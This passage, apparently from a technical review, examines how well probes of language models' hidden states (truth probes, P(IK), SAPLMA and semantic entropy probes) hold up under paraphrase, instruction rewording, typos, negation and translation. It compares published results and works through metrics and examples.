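The most negative result comes from Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five model architectures, Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible but incorrect ones. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. At the best layer, the probe distinguished the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every architecture.

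Zolfaghari then applied the direction to paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. One set replaced individual words, one changed the sentence structure, and one translated the question into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. With so few questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so most of these values are hard to distinguish from guessing. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the phrasing of the training questions.

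Zolfaghari reports no score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so the fall cannot be attributed to paraphrasing. Testing on new questions is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because keeping all examples of a question out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 in the main experiments. But those experiments may not be a fair comparison, because Zolfaghari lost access to the original computing environment and warns that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have been fine-tuned with a different configuration.

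Changing the adapters could greatly affect a probe's performance. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. LoRA training itself evidently leaves a strong trace. A probe that relies partly on the traces of one pair of adapters may fail on another pair, regardless of how the questions are worded.

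Two other findings count against the wording explanation. The same direction transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Those questions differ in both topic and phrasing, so a direction tied to the surface form of TruthfulQA questions should have failed there too. Also, within each model, the results for the three kinds of paraphrase differ by less than 0.02. Replacing a few words leaves most of a sentence intact, so it should do less harm than restructuring the sentence or translating it twice. The similar results suggest a cause that all three sets share, such as the adapters. Scoring the 106 original questions with the same adapters would settle this, because if they also scored around 0.55, the paraphrases would have had no effect.

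### What could reconcile the results

The probes of Mahaut and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues separate true content from false content within one model. Zolfaghari's probe separates two differently trained models, so it can succeed without any information about whether an answer is right. Even if paraphrasing did cause Zolfaghari's drop, the drop is therefore weak evidence about a probe that estimates one model's chance of answering correctly.

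Cho and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to that kind of probe either. On a multiple-choice dataset, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 when they supplied the answers and 0.69 when the same model chose its own. They tested stability under wrappers only on supplied answers, so it might also be lower when the model chooses its own.

Training data may also play a part. When two classes are as easy to separate as Zolfaghari's, many different weight vectors *w* fit the training data perfectly. Some rely on wording and others don't, and the training score can't distinguish them. More varied and difficult training data rules out more of the vectors that rely on wording, which may have helped the truth probes trained on 54,000 statements. Even simple data can let a probe rely on wording. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built statements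 about films, songs, cities and football players from templates, and found that the phrasing of some templates introduced spurious correlations. They dropped those templates for their main experiments. A probe trained on such a template could look accurate until it was tested on a paraphrase that removed the cue.

Finally, the rewordings differ in how directly they affect the probe's input. The wrappers leave the last token unchanged, but a full paraphrase often replaces it. For example, "Michie Mee is a actress by profession" ends in "profession", while "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee" ends in a name. Zolfaghari averages the hidden states of all tokens, so every word a paraphrase adds, removes or replaces affects the average. This could make that probe more sensitive to wording than one that reads a single unchanged token, though changing one or two words would affect the average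 less in a long text than in a short question.

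## Experiments that keep the question and reword the instruction

Rewording only the instruction, rather than the question, keeps the question's meaning fixed and ensures that a probe at the end of the question always reads the same last token. Xia and colleagues used this design to compare ten ways of estimating confidence on ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and on GPT-4o. Their questions came from SciQ (science questions), PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real web searches).

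Two of the ten estimators are probes that use final-layer hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is correct. SAPLMA, which follows Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, is a small neural network applied to the last token of the answer. The P(IK) probe is linear and is applied to the last token of the question. The other eight estimators use output probabilities, summary statistics of the internal states, the model's stated confidence or a separate text classifier. The probe results cover only the ten open models, because GPT-4o's hidden states are not public.

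Each model answered every question once under each of ten instructions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible". The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the answers. The robustness scale from the first section, 1 minus the average standard deviation of a question's scores, uses only the instructions that left the answer's meaning unchanged. On average, 88 percent of the instructions met this condition on TriviaQA, 86 percent on SciQ, 70 percent on Natural Questions and 64 percent on PopQA.

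Robustness can only range from 0.5 to 1, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. An estimator that output uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 would get a robustness of about 0.71.

### How far the two probes move

SAPLMA is the least robust of the ten estimators on all four datasets. Its robustness is 0.89 on SciQ and 0.92 on PopQA, so its scores for the same question have an average standard deviation of 0.11 and 0.08, respectively. Its robustness is 0.87 on Natural Questions and 0.86 on TriviaQA. P(IK) gets 0.98 on SciQ, 0.97 on PopQA and 0.96 on the other two. The table compares the probes with four other estimators and also gives sensitivity, which measures how much the score changes when the answer changes.

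| Estimator | SciQ: AUROC | SciQ: robustness | SciQ: sensitivity | PopQA: AUROC | PopQA: robustness | PopQA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (end of answer) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) (end of question) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Hidden score (one statistic of the hidden states) | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Sequence likelihood (probability of the answer's tokens) | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
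| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) (the model judges its own answer) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

These averages hide large differences between questions. On the titanium question, P(IK) ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 and SAPLMA from 0.00 to 0.98. SAPLMA scored above 0.9 under three instructions and below 0.4 under the other seven, although the answer meant the same every time. But when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs, SAPLMA scored at least 0.98 under all ten instructions, and P(IK) stayed between 0.88 and 0.95.

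SAPLMA's larger spread may come partly from differences in how the model words its answers. SAPLMA reads the answer, and two answers with the same meaning can end in different tokens. In the titanium example, the three instructions with high SAPLMA scores are also the three under which the model gave its answer a probability of 0.99 or more. That pattern would arise if the model had phrased the answer slightly differently under those three. Even under a single instruction, SAPLMA's scores for equivalent answers have an average standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the dataset. Separating the effect of the instruction from that of the answer's wording would require placing exactly the same answer after every instruction.

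The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of token position, because SAPLMA is nonlinear and P(IK) is linear. The results may not hold for other layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer usually comes before the final one, and an earlier layer could be either more or less stable.

Xia and colleagues found a mild improvement with model size after standardising the results within each model family, method and dataset, but it varied between methods and families. It was clearest for stated confidence and much less consistent for methods that use internal states. The model in the titanium example is the largest open model they tested, with 123 billion parameters.

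### Why steadiness is not enough

P(IK) is steady partly because it ignores the answer. To measure this, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question under one instruction and grouped them by meaning. *Stability* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group. *Sensitivity* compares the largest group *L* with the smallest group *S*. If *D*(*A*, *B*) is the average absolute difference between the score of an answer in *A* and the score of an answer in *B*, then

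sensitivity = average over questions of |*D*(*L*, *S*) − *D*(*L*, *L*)|

P(IK) has a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.00 on every dataset because a probe read before the answer cannot respond to it. SAPLMA responds to the answer, but often to the wrong feature of it. For example, a Qwen model naming the capital of Cao Wei, an ancient Chinese state, sometimes wrote "Luoyang" in Latin letters and sometimes in Chinese characters. SAPLMA gave one form 0.00 and the other 0.92, while P(IK) gave both 0.23.

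A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that standard metrics can fail to reveal that an estimator ignores the answer. They generated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a difficulty *d*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was correct with probability 1 − *d*. One simulated estimator always output 1 − *d*, so it was in effect a perfect P(IK) probe. Its calibration error was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC 0.83. The AUROC comes entirely from differences in difficulty between questions. With *p* = 1 − *d*, the scores of correct answers have density 2*p* and those of wrong answers 2(1 − *p*), so a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one with probability 5/6.

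Another simulated estimator output 0.5 for every answer to every question. It also had perfect stability, and its calibration error was 0.00 because half of the simulated answers were correct. But its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, so stability alone does not show that a probe is useful.

Whether zero sensitivity is a defect depends on the task. A system that must decide whether to answer needs a score before an answer exists. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that question-only probes predicted success better than the model's stated confidence. When models could reply "I don't know", they tended to do so on questions with low probe scores. But P(IK) does not help a system pick the best of several candidate answers.

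In Xia and colleagues' data, the estimators and models that ranked higher on robustness or stability tended to rank lower on sensitivity. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.47 between robustness and sensitivity and −0.80 between stability and sensitivity. It was −0.33 between robustness and AUROC, so the estimators that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones tended to be less robust.

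The sensitivity metric has faults of its own. Noise raises it, because the absolute value stops random differences from cancelling out. A simulated estimator that flipped the same weighted coin for every answer, regardless of content, had a sensitivity of 0.18, about as high as SAPLMA's values of 0.10 to 0.23. The metric also ignores the direction of the change. In the lens example from the first section, SAPLMA gave the wrong answer "Convex" 1.00 and the correct "Concave lens" 0.07, yet this question still contributes 0.23 to its sensitivity. SAPLMA's average sensitivity was 0.27 when one answer was right and the other wrong, compared with 0.17 when both were right or both wrong. That difference, along with its AUROC, is better evidence that SAPLMA detects something real.

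### The scale problem

Part of the trade-off arises because both properties are measured in raw score units. If an estimator's scores all lie between 0.68 and 0.73, they can't change much when either the instruction or the answer changes.

Platt scaling, for example, multiplies the sequence likelihood by one fitted constant, adds another and applies the sigmoid function σ. This keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.68 on SciQ and 0.84 on PopQA. But robustness on SciQ rises from 0.94 to 0.99, while sensitivity falls from 0.17 to 0.04. These changes occur because the scores are closer together, not because they contain new information. On the titanium question, their range shrinks from 0.79–1.00 to 0.68–0.73.

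The robustness metric favours weak estimators. A calibrated estimator that is poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones must give scores close to the overall rate of correct answers, so its scores barely vary. On TriviaQA, the hidden score has a robustness of 0.99 but an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

One remedy is to divide the within-question spread (the typical standard deviation of one question's scores across instructions) by the between-question spread (the standard deviation of the questions' average scores). Multiplying every score by a constant scales both spreads equally, so it does not change their ratio. Suppose probe A has a within-question spread of 0.06 and a between-question spread of 0.30, while probe B has 0.015 and 0.03. B has the higher robustness, 0.985 against 0.94, but its ratio is 0.5 and A's is 0.2, so a rewording is much more likely to change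 the order of two questions under B. A constant estimator no longer gets a perfect score, because its ratio is 0/0. Nonlinear rescaling such as Platt's leaves the ratio only roughly unchanged, so it is safer to compute the ratio on log-odds or ranks.

Researchers already use similar measures elsewhere. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) splits the variance of scores from two language-model judges over 50 repeated trials, and attributes 55.3 percent to differences between questions and 44.7 percent to noise within questions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies the idea to probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël built each probe from many wordings and found that differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the reported score. Adding test items could not fix this, because most of the remaining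 variance came from models responding differently to different wordings.

The intraclass correlation, a standard reliability measure, can also separate a shift common to all questions from changes that differ between them. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives two versions for comparing judges. Applied to *n* questions under *K* instructions, they are

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*K* − 1)·MSE)

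absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (*K* − 1)·MSE + *K*(MSC − MSE)/*n*)

In an analysis of variance, MSR, MSC and MSE are the mean squares for questions, instructions and the residual, respectively. If an instruction shifts the scores for all questions by the same amount, MSC rises, which lowers absolute agreement but not consistency. Absolute agreement therefore suits a system with a fixed threshold, and consistency suits one that only ranks questions.

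Xia and colleagues report only the spread within questions. SAPLMA's scores often lie near 0 or 1, so its spread between questions is probably large, and dividing the within-question spread by it would make SAPLMA look better relative to the others. It is not known whether P(IK) would still be ahead.

### Changed answers and larger changes of instruction

The experiment has no paraphrased questions, and its filter removes every case in which a new instruction changed the answer. Those cases make up 12 to 36 percent of the question-instruction pairs, depending on the dataset. They probably include many questions the model is unsure about, whose scores lie in the middle of the range and move most easily, so the published results may overstate robustness on an ordinary mix of questions. The metric can also overstate robustness. If all the other instructions change the answer to a question, only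 one score remains, so the standard deviation is 0 and the question counts as perfectly robust unless the researchers drop it.

Changed answers matter because they can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 paraphrases of each question with several instructions and sampling settings. It defines a "semantic illusion" as a confident error that at least one equivalent prompt corrects. For the median such question, the rewordings gave the right answer only 17 percent of the time with a Gemma model and 13 percent with a Llama model. The robustness metric cannot show whether P(IK) rises under the wordings that produce the right answer.

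The ten instructions are also close to synonymous. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested larger changes. They kept the wording of each answer fixed and measured its token probabilities after different prompts, for five models on four datasets. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability of being correct. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the ranking of the answers changed as well. Most of the gain in AUROC came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. The study measured token probabilities rather than probe outputs, but a model computes those probabilities from its final-layer hidden states, so those states must have changed considerably too.

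The effect of rewording also depends on which instruction changes. For stated confidence, Xia and colleagues measured an average robustness of 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The confidence rewordings were more varied, though, and included switching from numbers to phrases such as "Highly Likely". *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a small Qwen model for the components that drive its stated confidence, and found that six to eight of the ten most important stayed the same under three rewordings of the confidence request.

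A probe can give different scores to similar hidden states. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) compared a Qwen model's hidden states under three wordings of a short prompt, such as "Final answer:" and "My current best answer is". Their average cosine similarity was 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so one vector has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 0.3 times its own length. If that component lies partly along the probe's weight vector *w*, it can change the score.

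Two studies of truth probes suggest that adding an instruction or changing the format has a larger effect than rewording an instruction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that chat formatting shifts the overall level of a truth probe's scores, so they compare differences between groups of statements instead of raw scores. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on bare statements and applied them to the same kinds of statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" At some layers, AUROC dropped sharply even for simple facts about cities. The results were consistent when they replaced the new prompt's final colon with the full stop used in the bare statements, so the last token was not the cause. Probes trained under several differently worded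 instructions to judge the statement had weight vectors that pointed in similar directions, but these differed greatly from the weight vectors of probes trained without any instruction.

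## Experiments that retrain the probe on altered statements

A fixed probe can fail on reworded text for two reasons. The probe may be brittle, meaning that its weight vector *w* suits only the original wording, although another direction would still separate true statements from false ones in the new hidden states. Or the representation may be brittle, meaning that no direction separates true and false statements well in the new hidden states. More varied training data can repair a brittle probe but not a brittle representation, because no probe can recover a distinction that is missing from the hidden states.

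Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, illustrate the first case with hidden states of only three numbers. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so a probe that uses the first number classifies all four correctly. In Arabic, the true claims sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The first number is 4 or 6 for both true and false claims, so the English probe can't tell them apart. A probe trained on the Arabic states would use the second number and classify all four correctly.

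Researchers can therefore distinguish the two cases by training and testing a new probe on the altered text.

### Truth probes on typos, noise and unusual word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this test with more than 2,000 truth probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used four datasets. True-False is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, and the probe predicted whether that answer was right.

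They altered the statements in five ways: making one to five random character edits; inserting stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters; inverting the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"); negating them; and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. For each altered version, they trained new probes on some of the statements and tested them on the rest. They used a linear probe and Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, both at the last token. For comparison, they computed P(True) with six worked examples in the prompt.

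To put such different alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the *N* tokens *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁))

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10. Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how little a text resembles the model's training data, which is secret for most models. For OLMo, whose training data is public, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the text's six-token sequences appear in that data.

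They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset. A slope of zero means AUROC does not depend on how unfamiliar the text is, and a steep negative slope means AUROC falls quickly as the text becomes less familiar. On True-False with Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original text. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The paper's appendix swaps the two probes' slopes, and the table below follows the appendix.

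| Model (True-False dataset) | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |

The slopes are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor equals a correlation and cannot go below −1, and theirs go as low as −5.30 (the 70B Llama on MMLU). The same drop in AUROC also gives a steeper slope when it occurs over a narrower range of perplexity, so slopes are hard to compare between models with different ranges.

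A flat slope may only mean that the probe's AUROC was already low on the original text and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC on the original text was only 0.59. The same problem may affect Gemma-3 4B, which they call the most robust model. Its linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which is what a probe with a constant AUROC of 0.5 would produce. The problem also affects their comparison of MMLU topics. Virology has a slope of −0.05, but its AUROC started at 0.59, while high school world history started at 0.83 and has a slope of −2.04.

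The study's slope for MMLU varies with the set of questions. For the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, it is −1.76 on a selection of 11 topics and −0.53 on the full dataset. Three of the 11 are history topics with the longest questions in the benchmark and slopes between −1.80 and −2.04, which may explain part of the difference. On the questions that the model answers correctly, AUROC is higher but the slope is −0.67, about the same as on the full dataset, so the decline is not limited to facts the model doesn't know. But Haller and colleagues selected these questions by the model's answers to the original wording, so the model may have got some of the altered versions wrong.

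### Negation

Negation is not a paraphrase, because it reverses a statement's truth value, but retraining on negated statements can show why a probe fails. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated versions of its training statements. When Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on negated statements, AUROC did not fall. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not the model's representation.

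Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested both kinds of probe on the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. A probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries ranked the negated statements backwards, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from the unit Laubrock reports). A probe trained on negated statements reached an AUROC of 1 in both models. Laubrock attributes the backwards ranking to the first probe detecting whether the city and the country belong together and ignoring the negation.

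Whether a fixed probe fails in this way depends on the model and the layer. When Laubrock repeated the test after supervised fine-tuning (training the models on example dialogues), the probe trained on simple statements ranked the negated ones in the right order, with AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98. Poulis and colleagues found the reversal in layers 4 to 10 of an 8B Llama model but good transfer in the middle layers. These results help explain a disagreement in the literature, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. All of Laubrock's models contained the information needed to classify negated statements, but in some of them, training the probe on simple statements produced a direction that didn't account for negation.

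A probe's failure to transfer between tasks is similarly weak evidence that information is missing. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and got AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.61 to 0.96. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the weight vectors of probes trained on different tasks mostly had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, and that probes with more similar weight vectors transferred better.

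### Does the decline come from the representation?

Even the retrained probes performed worse on noisy, inverted and translated text. Haller and colleagues infer that the models' representations of truth are brittle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) partly supports this kind of inference, since it treats the failure of every probe researchers try as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

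One alternative is that the alterations removed information from the text itself. A single wrong character can turn "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into a false statement that still has the label "true", and punctuation every five characters breaks up most names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how misleading a falling score can be in such cases. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task for which the best possible prediction is known exactly. When the data became noisier, the share of variance a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling, the most that any method could explain from the full input, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The floor, which is what a simple part of the input explains by itself, rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Garg therefore computes

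share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This ratio was 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 before the change and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 after it, so the hidden states had kept about the same share of the available information. Haller and colleagues have no such ceiling, but the proportion of altered statements that human readers can restore to the original would give a rough one.

The Yoda alteration largely avoids this problem because it reorders the words without replacing them. AUROC fell under this alteration too, roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. This is the study's best evidence that the representation is brittle.

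Haller and colleagues retrained the probe on altered statements but kept the layer that worked best on the original text, so another layer may have separated the altered statements better. Random typos also distort each statement differently, so a probe may need more examples to learn the same distinction. More training data would raise the probe's AUROC in that case, but not if the hidden states had lost the distinction.

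Results from the 70B Llama give some reason to think the information survived. On True-False, the slope is −1.53 for its non-linear probe but only −0.37 for its P(True). The model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so P(True) could not keep separating true from false statements if those states no longer distinguished them at any layer. The comparison is not exact, because P(True) uses a prompt with worked examples and may have started from a lower AUROC.

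Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to explain the whole decline. Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, and some high-perplexity MMLU topics had flatter slopes than low-perplexity topics.

The study also does not test ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of their alterations are unnatural, and explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unusual enough for their purpose. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites them for "sensitivity to paraphrases and typos". The results do not carry over directly to P(IK), because a P(IK) version of the experiment would need new answers and new labels for every altered question.

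### Translation

The translation result seems to conflict with Mahaut and colleagues' finding that truth probes trained on English still worked on French and Polish without retraining. If a probe works in French without retraining, this shows that the French hidden states separate true statements from false ones. A retrained probe can perform poorly even when the hidden states do separate them, because its training may have been at fault.

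The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Mahaut and colleagues' probes also did worse on statements translated into French, with an AUPRC of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with roughly 0.87 to 0.96 in English. A similar drop in Haller and colleagues' experiment would count as a clear decline. The studies also used different models and translation systems, and Mahaut and colleagues trained on about nine times as many statements as True-False contains.

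Ahmad and colleagues provide more direct evidence that translation removes only a little of the information. They tested eight models on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The models' own verdicts had a lower AUROC and fell further, from 0.870 to 0.823. In the most extreme case, a 3B Llama model judging claims in Arabic, the verdict had an AUROC of only 0.523, while a probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.871. When they rotated and shifted the Arabic hidden states at three layers to align them with the English ones, the verdict's AUROC rose to 0.841. A rotation and a shift can't add information about a claim, so the hidden states must already have contained it.

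### Measuring the movement of hidden states directly

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far hidden states move when the wording changes, rather than how well a probe performs. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems) and 76,766 queries, about 17 per item. Each item has an original question and versions that paraphrase it, change its format, add context or translate it. Twenty people each checked a separate part of the rewritten questions and corrected or removed those whose meaning had changed.

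Their main measure, latent state stability (LSS), uses the last token of the prompt, as a P(IK) probe usually does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the hidden states of different layers to a common space with a linear map called J-Lens, and average the states of all queries of one type, such as all paraphrases of a question.
2. For each type, find the single rotation, rescaling and shift that best moves these averages onto the states of the original questions. Fit it on other items, then apply it to the item in question.
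3. Measure the distance that remains between the item's state and its original state, and divide it by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind.
4. Take the median of this ratio over the types of query and average it over the last quarter of the layers. If the result is *D*, then LSS = 1/(1 + *D*).

An LSS of 0.5 thus means that rewording moved the state as far as the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, even after step 2 removed the movement common to all items. Average LSS on the facts ranged from 0.30 for a 1B OLMo 2 model (about 2.3 times that distance) to 0.64 for a 70B Llama model (about 0.6 times). A second measure, knowledge topology stability, is the rank correlation between the items' pairwise distances before and after rewording. It was between 0.80 and 0.92 on the facts, so items that were close together under one wording tended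 to stay close under another.

The rotation, rescaling and shift in step 2 removed 93 to 96 percent of the squared movement. These changes are all reversible, so they destroy no information. A fixed probe can fail after such a change, as in the Arabic example, but a retrained linear probe can compensate for it fully. Most of the movement that Shi and colleagues measured could therefore break a fixed probe without damaging the representation. The remaining 4 to 7 percent could still matter if it lies along the directions that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

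The remaining movement is somewhat related to behaviour. Shi and colleagues tested a 7B Qwen model on types of rewording that they had left out of the LSS calculation. Among questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on the reworded versions was 83.8 percent for items with high LSS and 66.3 percent for items with low LSS. But LSS added little to output features in predicting which answers would fail. Output features alone gave an AUROC of 0.715, adding LSS raised it to 0.717, and adding both measures raised it to 0.733. Larger models were not always more stable. From the 14B to the 32B Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.81 while LSS fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

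LSS only indirectly indicates what happens to a probe. Probes usually take the model's raw hidden states as input, and when Shi and colleagues computed LSS on raw states, the resulting ranking of models correlated at only 0.47 with the original. Averaging over all queries of one type can also hide a single paraphrase whose representation moves a long way.

### Why a state can move far without changing the score

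Shi and colleagues point out that a whole region of hidden states leads a model to produce the same word, because the word only has to score higher than every other word. A hidden state can vary even more without changing a linear probe's score, which responds only to movement along *w*. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a movement in a random direction typically has a component along *w* of only about 1/64 of its length. A state could therefore move as far as the typical distance between two facts and leave the score almost unchanged. Rewording a statement does not move the state in a random direction, so the true component may be larger or smaller.

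LSS can also be high when a fixed probe's scores change. If a new template shifts every hidden state by the same amount along *w*, step 2 removes the shift and LSS is 1, even though every score has changed. LSS alone therefore does not determine whether a fixed probe's scores are steady.

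## Semantic entropy probes and their dependence on the prompt

A semantic entropy probe (SEP) predicts whether a model would give much the same answer each time when asked the same question repeatedly. Kossen and colleagues introduced SEPs in 2024 as a substitute for sampling several answers to every question, which takes more compute. SEPs are harder to test for stability than truth probes because the quantity they predict depends on the prompt. Two wordings of a question can produce different spreads of answers, and a good SEP should then give them different scores.

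No published study seems to have tested an SEP on paraphrases. The available evidence is indirect and comes from how the method produces its labels, the experiments Kossen and colleagues ran, and later work on probes that predict correctness.

### From ten answers to one label

The model first answers a question by always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers store a hidden state from this run, taken at the last token of either the prompt or the answer. The model then answers the same prompt ten more times at temperature 1, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers can differ.

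Next, the researchers group the ten answers by meaning. An answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new group. A small language-inference model judged entailment for short answers, and GPT-3.5 did so for long ones. If *p*ₖ is the share of the ten answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

This entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten differ. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) Answers can also be grouped without an entailment model. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies SEPs to programming tasks and groups the sampled programs by their behaviour when run, so two programs with different code but the same behaviour count as one answer.

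Logistic regression needs labels of 0 or 1, so Kossen and colleagues split the entropies into low and high. They choose the threshold γ that keeps each entropy as close as possible to the average of its own side, by minimising

Σ (*H* − mean of the low side)² + Σ (*H* − mean of the high side)²

Suppose six training questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.09, 1.61 and 1.83. Splitting them between 0.80 and 1.09 gives a total squared error of 0.61, while moving the split by one question in either direction gives 0.72 or 0.73. Any threshold between 0.80 and 1.09, such as 0.9, is therefore optimal.

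This makes "high" relative. If a new template raised every question's entropy by 0.3, the threshold would also rise by 0.3 and every label would stay the same. An entropy of 1.1 would then count as low for a probe trained under the new template but high for one trained under the old template. Scores from SEPs trained under different templates are therefore not directly comparable.

The last step is to fit a logistic regression to the stored hidden states, using 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. The basic probe uses one hidden state, but the researchers joined the states of five neighbouring layers for their summary results. The score is the estimated probability that entropy is high, so, unlike P(IK), it rises with uncertainty.

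### A rewording can flip the label

Suppose that the ten answers to a question fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

After a rewording, the groups are 4, 3 and 3:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09

With a threshold of 0.9, the first wording gets the label "low" and the second "high". The question still asks for the same fact, and the model's most common answer may not have changed either, but an SEP trained on both wordings would have to learn opposite labels for them. (Units differ between papers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives 1.16 for the same 7-2-1 split because it uses bits, and its ten answers come from ten paraphrases, not from one prompt.)

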